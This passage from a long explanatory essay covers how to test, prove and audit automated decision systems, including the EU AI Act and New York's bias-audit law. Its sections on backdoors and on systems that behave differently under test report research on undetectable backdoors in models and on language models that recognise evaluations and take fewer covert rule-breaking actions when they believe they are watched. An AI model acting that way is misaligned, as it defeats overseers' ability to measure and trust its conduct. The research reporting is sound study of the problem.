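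An update breaks that assumption even when its purpose is to remove a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the system. On a strict reading, the count of clean tests returns to zero with every release, but few developers could work that way. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too little data for firm conclusions. It assesses each new release separately by other methods before using it. Its crash figures therefore describe an average over many versions, weighted towards recent ones, and the next version could be better or worse.

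The benefit agency could avoid starting again by running versions 3.2 and 3.3 on the same 30,000 claims and asking caseworkers to review only those on which the decisions differ. If the versions differ on 40 claims, the review takes days instead of years. The old results remain valid for every claim on which the two versions agree. But if developers used these claims to tune version 3.3, or if the population has changed since, the comparison is a less reliable guide to how version 3.3 will perform on new claims.

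### Choosing tests more carefully

Random tests are an inefficient way to find rare faults. *Combinatorial testing* looks for faults that appear only when certain values occur together. Ten yes-or-no fields on a claim form have 1,024 possible combinations, but six well-chosen claims can cover every pair of values for any two fields. In 2004, researchers led by Richard Kuhn at the US standards agency NIST studied failures in conventional software, such as browsers and medical device software, and reported that each involved no more than six interacting conditions. A learned model may combine dozens of inputs at once, so covering every pair, or even every group of six, gives less assurance.

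*Stress testing* runs a system under extreme conditions, such as heavy traffic or unusually long inputs. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this inference rarely holds for software, because software failures usually come from particular combinations of events rather than from extreme load or input size. A model that handles an income of zero and an income of 50,000 may still fail at 14,200. They consider stress tests useful for finding bugs but of little value for estimating reliability.

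Neither method samples cases as they occur in use, so 30,000 such tests without a failure do not justify the 1 in 10,000 claim. The faults these methods uncover are still real, and developers may find them much sooner this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their argument after 20 years, that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator is accurate and whether the *test oracle*, the program that decides if each answer is right, is correct. A billion simulated miles show little about winter driving if the simulator models tyres on ice badly. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results cover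 only crashes that human drivers had, and a driverless car may also have crashes that human drivers would not.

With *staged deployment*, an organisation starts small and expands as evidence builds up. The agency might let the model decide 1,000 claims, with a caseworker checking every refusal before the letter goes out, then 10,000 with checks on a sample. If the error rate is 1%, the first stage produces about ten errors, and the caseworker can correct the wrongful refusals. Using real claims removes much of the worry about representativeness, but it exposes real people to a system whose error rate is still unknown. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that nobody may be able to gauge the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are on the road. Littlewood and Strigini treat a lower initial requirement as a political decision about acceptable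 risk, and think the public should be able to recognise it as one. Armed forces can make less use of staged deployment because they can't gather most of their evidence in combat before approving a weapon.

### What earlier evidence can add

Nobody approves a system on test results alone. The supplier may have a good record, or the design may be simple. Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine such evidence with tests. In the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, the probability that a system will run for a further t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is:

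((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The numbers a and b represent what the observer believed before testing. For one version of complete ignorance, the formula reduces to t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must get nearly all the confidence from prior beliefs.

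A supplier's record rarely justifies the confidence that a safety-critical system needs. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, and the observer began with no opinion about its success rate, the probability that the next project succeeds is 11/12. That leaves a one in twelve chance of failure, which is far too high for an aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

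Expert judgement has a related weakness. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who makes a claim about a system's probability of failure without being certain of it. Say the expert is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than 1 case in 10,000. If nothing is known about the remaining 1%, the cautious assumption is that the system would then always fail. The probability of failure on the next case could be as high as:

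0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101

That is about 1 in 100, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's doubt. Evidence that reduces this doubt would change the result, but asking for a stronger claim, such as 1 in a million, would hardly affect it.

### Whether proof can replace testing

A proof could in principle cover every possible case. People sometimes object that Rice's theorem rules this out. In 1953 Henry Rice showed that, for any non-trivial property of what programs compute (one that some programs have and others lack), no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

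The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. If a fixed model has finitely many possible inputs, a computer can in principle try them all. Suppose the benefit model takes an income from 0 to 50,000, a household size from 1 to 10 and a number of earlier claims from 0 to 20. That makes 50,001 × 10 × 21 = 10,500,210 possible claims. At 100,000 a second, the agency could score them all in under two minutes. It could then prove, without sampling or making assumptions about the population, that a lower income never turns a payment into a refusal, for example.

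Larger models are harder to verify because of the computation required. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, so verification tools analyse whole regions of inputs at once. Many neural networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit therefore has two modes, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes. The tools are designed to rule out most of these combinations without checking each one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Their tool, Reluplex, checked networks of 300 units that generate collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, and some checks took hours.

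Tools have improved a great deal since then. The benchmarks in the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But network size alone is a misleading measure of what these tools can do, because the difficulty of a proof depends as much on the property being proved. A typical proof for a large classifier shows that no change to one picture within a stated small range will alter its label, and each further picture needs its own proof. The cryptographic proofs described earlier can handle much larger models because they check only one calculation on one input.

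Proofs also need a mathematical statement of what the system should do. The agency can write down "a lower income never causes a refusal", but "the model refuses only people who do not qualify" depends on facts outside the model. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to formal descriptions of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality, and that the proof itself can contain errors. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Proof is much stronger than testing for narrow properties of small models, but it can't establish how often a model will be wrong about people.

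### Backdoors that no test can find

Random testing assumes that nobody has deliberately hidden faults, but a dishonest supplier could place one where testers will not look. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a supplier can hide a *backdoor*, a secret way to change a model's decision by slightly altering the input, so that no efficient test will reveal it.

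Their first construction works with any model and uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects log entries. The supplier adds a small program that checks whether some details of the input, such as the last digits of many numbers, form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the program overrides the normal decision. The supplier holds the private key and can sell valid inputs to applicants who want to be accepted. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only send inputs and see outputs therefore can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

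An expert who reads the code might notice the added program. The second construction avoids this, but only for certain simple kinds of model whose training begins with random numbers. The supplier runs the normal training procedure but chooses the random numbers in a special way. Even an expert with the complete model and its training data can't efficiently distinguish the result from a model trained honestly. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems, including one from lattice-based cryptography, are hard to solve, and it does not cover the large networks in commercial use.

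The theorems also don't rule out every defence. The benefit model with 10.5 million possible claims has too few inputs to hide a secure signature, and the agency could compare its decision on every possible claim with a trusted copy's. For a model that reads letters or images, the agency could control the training, using random numbers the supplier can't choose. Later work by Goldwasser and others showed that, for some kinds of task, a user can remove or weaken a backdoor without first detecting it. The 2022 result does mean that testing a finished model can't provide a general guarantee that an untrusted supplier has hidden nothing in it.

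### Systems that behave differently under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a deliberate fault of this kind. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in about 482,000 cars could detect an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The cars ran their full pollution controls during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

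Repeating the official test would never have exposed this, because the software would have detected the test every time. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in three cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, met the limit in the laboratory but greatly exceeded it on the road.

Language models can also recognise tests without being programmed to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary conversations.

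That experiment asked the models directly, which may have led them to notice something they would otherwise have ignored. Anthropic instead measured unprompted remarks when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 with an automated system that invents scenarios. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts. The experiments with planted hints showed that written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the answer, so the model may also have noticed signs of a test in some of the other 87%. The rate also depends on how artificial the scenarios are, and both figures come from models that developers have since replaced.

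There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4%.

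For such a model, the rule of three gives a limit on misbehaviour only in situations that look like tests. More tests of the same kind will lower that limit but won't establish one for other situations. The remedy, as with the Volkswagens, is to measure the system where it can't distinguish a test from real use. A benefit model that reads only three numbers can't distinguish a test claim in the usual format from a real one. If the agency used a language model that reads letters and looks up records, staff could mix copies of old claims into the live queue, with ordinary dates and reference numbers, and cancel the resulting decisions before any letter went out.

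## What outside auditors can learn, and how access limits them

The agency's own staff can mix copies of old claims into the live queue. An outside auditor needs the agency's help to do that, and without it can examine only what the agency or the law allows.

### What each kind of access opens

An auditor with *black-box access* can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With *grey-box access* the auditor also sees some internal values, such as the score behind a refusal. *White-box access* opens the whole model, including its weights, and lets the auditor retrain it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add *outside-the-box access*, meaning information about how people built and use the system. For the benefit model, the possibilities look like this:

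| What the auditor gets | A question it opens | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Which facts does the agency claim to use? | Does the running system match the description? |
| Black-box queries | Does changing the recorded gender change the decision? | Do real claimants get the same answers? |
| Logs | How often did caseworkers overrule the score? | Are any refusals missing? |
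| Model internals | Does the model infer nationality and use it? | Who knew about this and accepted it? |
| Training data | Did past caseworkers refuse irregular earners more often? | Did the model learn that pattern? |
| Interviews with staff | Why did officials choose 0.7000? | Is their account true? |

Casper and co-authors argue chiefly that queries can reveal a failure but can't show that there are none, because most systems have too many possible inputs to try. Queries also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a harmful request before it reaches the model, the auditor doesn't learn how the model would have responded.

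Access to a model's internals can help an auditor test for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With black-box access, an auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, ask the same questions, and compare the answers. An auditor with white-box access can also use a probe to check whether the user's politics can be detected in the model's activations. If they can't, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, and this is stronger evidence against such sycophancy than any list of matching answers.

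Even a little more access can help, such as seeing the system's scores as well as its decisions. Changing the recorded nationality on a claim will rarely turn a payment into a refusal, so an auditor who sees only decisions may need thousands of queries to notice an effect. With access to scores, the auditor would notice if the change added 0.01 to every claim's score.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They note that it works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act: there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as input/output auditing, than direct access to source code. Casper and co-authors call this claim unsubstantiated.

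### Whether auditors make good use of internals

Recent tests give the black-box side some support. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent tools for investigating models with hidden behaviours and measured how often it identified the behaviour. The agent did best with black-box tools that had extra software to support the questioning. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made little difference on another.

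Internal evidence can make an audit worse. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) studied reports written by a language model acting as auditor. When the model received only internal evidence, it used that evidence but tied its findings less closely to the documents under review. It also produced plausible reports from evidence that the researchers had shuffled. Packages that combined several kinds of evidence did better, but they were also larger, which may explain the gain.

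Both studies tested AI auditors using current interpretability tools, so they provide little evidence about what auditors can learn from training data, internal test reports or interviews. AuditBench also had no operator who could swap in better-behaved models during the audit, and the case for deeper access is strongest where an operator might do that.

What auditors can learn also depends on how much time they have. A longer evaluation lets them design tests for the particular model and repeat any that go wrong. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, both outside groups, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes describing each evaluation by the evaluators' access to the model, the information they have about it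 and the time they are allowed. The lowest level in this scheme combines black-box access with minimal information, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model or its design. Casper and co-authors suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, or hosting the auditors in a secure room, much as nuclear facilities host international inspectors. Remote access needs careful design, because an auditor may be able to reconstruct weights from other internal values.

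### A pass mark of 0.80 and a group of fifty

An audit can also fail because it covers too few people, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of applicants from one group and 24% from another. The ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80, which just satisfies the US "four-fifths rule" that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's (quoted in *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang, 2022). New York City's bias-audit law uses such ratios.

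If the second group has only 50 people, 24% means that the tool selected 12 of them. The standard error of that rate is:

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 50) = 0.060

A 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the tool's underlying rate for the second group could be from about 12% to 36%. Even if the auditor knows the first group's 30% rate exactly, the ratio could be between about 0.4 and 1.2. The tool might therefore select the second group less than half as often as the first, or more often.

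If the tool had selected 11 people instead of 12, the ratio would have been 0.73 and the tool would have failed. With a group this size, a tool that selects both groups at a true rate of 30% would fail about 14% of the time, and a tool with a true ratio of 0.60 would pass about 18% of the time.

An auditor can report the whole range, but someone has to decide what counts as a pass. If a tool passes only when its entire range is at or above 0.80, the tool that treats both groups alike would fail about 86% of the time. If a tool fails only when its entire range is below 0.80, the tool with a true ratio of 0.60 would pass about 70% of the time. The first rule puts the risk of error on employers, and the second puts it on applicants. Only more data reduces both risks, and narrowing the range to between 0.75 and 0.85 would take about 3,100 people in the second group.

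### When the audited party sees the questions

Larger samples don't help auditors if the answers are false. Meta runs a public library of advertisements that regulators can search for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators' searches would have suggested that the problem was shrinking, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

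An automated system makes this easier. Let h be the model that decides real cases and S the set of test cases the auditor sends. The audited company sees S and can answer with a different model, h′. The auditor measures the gap, d, between the two groups' selection rates and passes the company if the gap is no larger than a tolerance, ε. If the smaller group in S has n cases, the number of answers the company must change is at least:

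m = (|d| − ε) × n

Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each group, and allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points. The hiring tool selects 60 from the first group and 48 from the second, a gap of 6 points. That is 1 point over the limit, or 0.01 × 200 = 2 applications. If the company changes two rejections in the second group to acceptances, it reaches 50 out of 200 and passes without changing how it treats real applicants.

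Cen and Alur count it as an advantage of black-box audits that the results faithfully reflect how a system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor tests the same model the company uses. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that an auditor with no other source of evidence can't detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness standard, because a fair and honest company could have given the same ones. A company can exploit the same weakness when it gives a false explanation for a single decision.

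A failing result is therefore more informative than a passing one. A company has no obvious reason to fake discrimination, so a failing result is hard to dismiss as manipulation.

### Choosing questions that leave no room to change

A company can also answer honestly and change its model afterwards. Yan and Zhang asked whether an auditor could prevent this by choosing questions cleverly. They call an audit *manipulation-proof* if every model the company could switch to without changing its answers on S has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate.

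Random questions usually fail this test. If a group has 200 members and the auditor checks 100, the company can later change its decisions on the other 100, moving the group's selection rate by as much as 50 percentage points. But suppose the auditor knows that the system can only apply an income limit, refusing everyone above some whole number between 0 and 50,000. The auditor can then find the exact limit in 16 questions by halving the range each time. No other limit gives the same answers, so the company cannot change the limit later without contradicting them.

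The result depends on strong assumptions. The auditor must know what type of model the company uses and how the population is distributed, including who belongs to which group. The company must answer truthfully during the audit and never change an answer it has given. Yan and Zhang found the method that needs the fewest questions in the worst case, but it takes too much computation to be practical. They also designed a faster method that needs nearly as few questions.

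Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, showed how much rests on knowing the type of model. They kept the other assumptions but let the company use a model flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions. One answer then reveals nothing about the next, and no strategy beats picking cases at random in the right proportions from each group. The width of the range in which the true gap could end up is:

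2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 0 audited)

The gap between groups can run from −1 to 1, a range of 2. In the worst case, auditing 10% of each group narrows that range only to 1.8. In tests on three datasets, flexible models such as boosted decision trees came close to this worst case on two. Simple linear models left a much narrower range on the larger datasets.

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much a company can widen the gap between two groups' selection rates after an audit of B people. The gap can grow by at least (N − B) ÷ s, where N is the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and the company selects 150 from the first and 120 from the second. It could accept the 350 it rejected from the first group and reject the 120 it accepted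 from the second, so N is 470. After an audit of 100 people, it could still widen the gap by at least (470 − 100) ÷ 500, or 74 percentage points.

These worst cases assume that a company can choose any model. A real employer also wants good staff, and one that accepted nearly everybody from one group and almost nobody from the other would soon attract attention. In tests with ordinary models, the possible increase stayed below the theoretical figure. Still, the results show that an audit certificate provides little evidence about a flexible model unless something else, such as a proof of which model ran, ties the company to the model it submitted.

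### Evidence the company does not control

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), by Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, considers a remedy in which the auditor already knows the correct decisions for a set of cases. A company that changes its answers to look fair will probably get more of these cases wrong, and too many errors would expose it. The auditor must keep the correct decisions secret, because a company that knew them could choose changes that look both fair and accurate.

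The method assumes that an honest company's model would pass the accuracy check and that a fair set of answers could pass it too. But honest models also make mistakes, and in experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points among errors that looked normal. With enough data, they could no longer do this when the task was to recognise a smile, which models do accurately. In most of the other tests, they could still hide some gap even with 5,000 cases.

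The auditor could instead compare the audit's answers with those ordinary users get. Researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data service and its public site during the 2024 European elections. But the two sources rarely match perfectly. A hiring company's audit service might list each applicant's gender, for example, while its public site accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to infer gender from first names.

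Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and co-authors used a rule for French names that was right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, the rule's errors alone would produce about seven mismatches for an honest company, so a much larger number would suggest manipulation. In their simulation, 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of catching a company that had changed 32% of the negative decisions for women. The method assumes that the company can't recognise the auditor on its public site. The auditor must also measure the rule's error rate independently, because a company that supplied the figure could exaggerate it to hide its changes.

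A third approach hides from the company which cases the auditor checks. In the protocol that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose, the company and auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then reads some of the answers using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. Because the company can't tell which answers the auditor will read, it would have to falsify many more of them to manipulate the audit. The auditor also includes some *canaries*, cases for which it already knows the answer that real users get.

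The researchers calculated the chance of catching a company that hides half of its gap. They used 50 canaries and assumed the company would fail to recognise 80% of them. For race in the COMPAS records, hiding the questions raised the chance from 68% to 90%. For a set of social media posts in which one language group made up only 8% of the cases, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. Small groups are again the hardest to protect, because the company needs to change so few answers. The company also knows the full set of cases, so it could still behave differently on cases outside that set.

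### Who pays, who sets the criteria and who may publish

These methods all depend on an auditor who wants to find problems. Verma and colleagues note that internal audits help developers improve their systems, but that outsiders don't regard them as independent and seldom see the results. Hiring an outside firm doesn't fully solve the problem of independence if the company can switch to a more agreeable firm the next year.

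Financial auditing is a partial model for AI auditing. US companies pay their own auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires those auditors to follow conflict-of-interest rules, and a public board sets common standards for them. AI auditing has no equivalent, and Casper and co-authors warn that without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors can see.

The choice of criteria can decide an audit's result before the audit begins. The German Marshall Fund's policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires in some settlements, which measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, even though court rulings against some of its services during the same period suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

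An auditor with access to a system may still lack the right to publish what they find. Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets, but if they also cover the findings, the company can suppress an unfavorable report. Human rights groups accused Facebook executives of delaying and narrowing an assessment of the company's effects in India. An agreement could instead protect the model's weights and the claimants' data while guaranteeing the auditor's right to publish the result and method and to disclose any access the company refused.

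### The audit-washing objection

The German Marshall Fund warns that a weak audit can be worse than none. It uses the term *audit-washing* for when a company gains credit for submitting to an audit too weak to find its problems. A pass may also discourage regulators and journalists from looking further. The results on manipulation strengthen this objection, since the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to give auditors false answers.

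Even a good audit may have no effect. In 2018 Facebook hired Laura Murphy, who had earlier worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead an audit of its effects on civil rights. The final report, in 2020, found that some of the company's decisions were significant setbacks for civil rights. Facebook was not obliged to adopt any of the audit's proposals, and it promised to adopt more of them but not all.

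Yet that audit did inform the public. Although Facebook paid for it, the report was damning, and it put specific criticisms on record that people could compare with the company's later conduct. Critics returned to the same shortcomings after the whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021.

Limited audits can also deter cheating. In the calculations by Godinot, Azogagh and co-authors, an ordinary audit with 50 canaries had only a 20% chance of catching a lender that hid half of its gender gap. If the lender cheated in five such audits, each with new canaries, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 68%, or about 90% with hidden questions. Those odds would worry a lender facing a large fine but would mean little if the only consequence was a critical report.

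The objection is therefore strongest when auditors claim more than they tested. Casper and co-authors recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results. An auditor of the benefit agency might report that the model passed on 400 test claims, that the agency knew which claims were used, and that nobody checked the answers against decisions on real claims. A claimant's lawyer could then see that the audit had not ruled out discrimination, and ask the tribunal to order the missing check.

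## What civil law requires, and what compliance has looked like

A tribunal can order a missing check only if the agency still has the evidence it requires, and the agency may keep very little unless a law makes it keep more. The European Union and New York City have both passed such laws. The EU's main duties do not yet apply, but New York's have applied since 2023, long enough for researchers and state auditors to examine the results.

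### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. The benefit agency's model would therefore count as high-risk in the EU. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

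| Duty | What it requires | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | The system can log events automatically throughout its life | Any rule whose fields appear in the log |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | Decisions recent enough to have a log |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can interpret the output, override it and stop the system | Whether the override works, but not how carefully anyone considers a score |
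| Testing and accuracy (Articles 9 and 15) | The provider tests against measures it chose beforehand and declares the system's accuracy | The declared figure, given the same version and test cases |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses data on performance in use | Whether a plan exists, and the error rate if someone finds out the right answers |

The testing duty comes closest to a testable requirement, because the provider must choose the measure before it sees the result. But the Act sets no maximum error rate. A provider could declare that its benefit model wrongly refuses 10% of eligible people, and the agency could verify that figure without learning whether 10% is acceptable. For most Annex III uses, providers assess their own compliance without an outside body, though authorities can ask for the documents and logs later.

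Nobody can yet say how well organisations meet these duties, because the EU has postponed them. The Council adopted the law that delays them, the Digital Omnibus, on 29 June 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The Portuguese law firm VdA says the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products. The delay was meant to leave time for standards and guidelines, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

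### What Article 12 leaves open

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The log must capture events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. These purposes do not include helping someone challenge a decision. A supplier could reasonably argue that weekly error counts and a list of software changes serve all three purposes, although neither would help the claimant at 0.7001.

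Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for faces on a watch list. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list omits the match score, the threshold and the software version. If a police force had a rule that officers may act only on scores above 0.90, an auditor could not tell from these fields alone whether officers had followed it. The fields also cover only inputs that produced a match, so an auditor could not use them to work out how often the system failed to recognise someone.

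The article also doesn't require hash chains, outside checkpoints or a second record, so a compliant log could still be editable or have missing entries.

Engineers have begun to fill in the details themselves. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide lists several kinds of record for the first of the three purposes, including a log of the model's outputs, identifiers for each version of the training data, and a run number that lets engineers reconstruct how they built the model. An agency that followed this guidance would have both build and case traceability. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. In the benefit agency, such a log might show that a caseworker clicked "confirm"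 but not that the caseworker believed a colleague had already checked the income.

Standards are supposed to settle much of this. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, two relevant ones were still drafts: ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. If a system follows a European standard that the EU has formally adopted for this purpose, it is legally presumed to comply. The log fields chosen for such a standard may therefore matter more to auditors than the wording of Article 12.

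### What a company must explain

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone who receives a solely automated decision with serious effects already has a right to an explanation and can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy. When she asked for reasons, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet provided no further information, but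 the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling.

CK went back to court, where an expert proposed a much fuller disclosure. She would receive the data used about her, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. She would also receive a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

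The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complicated system does not excuse the company from this duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

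A counterfactual about the benefit claimant's earlier claims could satisfy that suggestion without revealing the out-of-date income. The same GDPR article gives people a separate right to a copy of their data, which would help the claimant more. The copy would show an income of 14,200, which the claimant could compare with a payslip.

Checking the explanation itself is harder. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to verify it, but the Court's answer doesn't require that. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, but a person who sees only their own case usually can't detect one, as the bouncer problem showed. Unusually, CK had a score that contradicted the refusal, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it had obtained the actual result.

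Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, or would expose other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The procedure could help with verification, since an authority that has the formula can check the explanation against it even if the person never sees the formula.

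Such disputes can outlast the records. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court's answer. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Unless another law or a court order requires longer retention, a deployer could lawfully delete the log of a refusal before anyone rules on the dispute.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to *automated employment decision tools*, which score, classify or recommend applicants and candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful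 use is a separate violation.

The rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prescribe how to calculate an *impact ratio*. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the number of people selected by the number who applied to get a selection rate. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.98. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

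Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, the number of people with no recorded sex or race, and the date they began using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

This duty is far more exact than Article 12, so outsiders can find mistakes without access to the tool. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In some tables, the stated selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition.

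### Why a missing audit is not proof of a violation

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

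These results come from the law's first months and from employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed. Even so, the numbers are very low for a practice that is widespread according to surveys.

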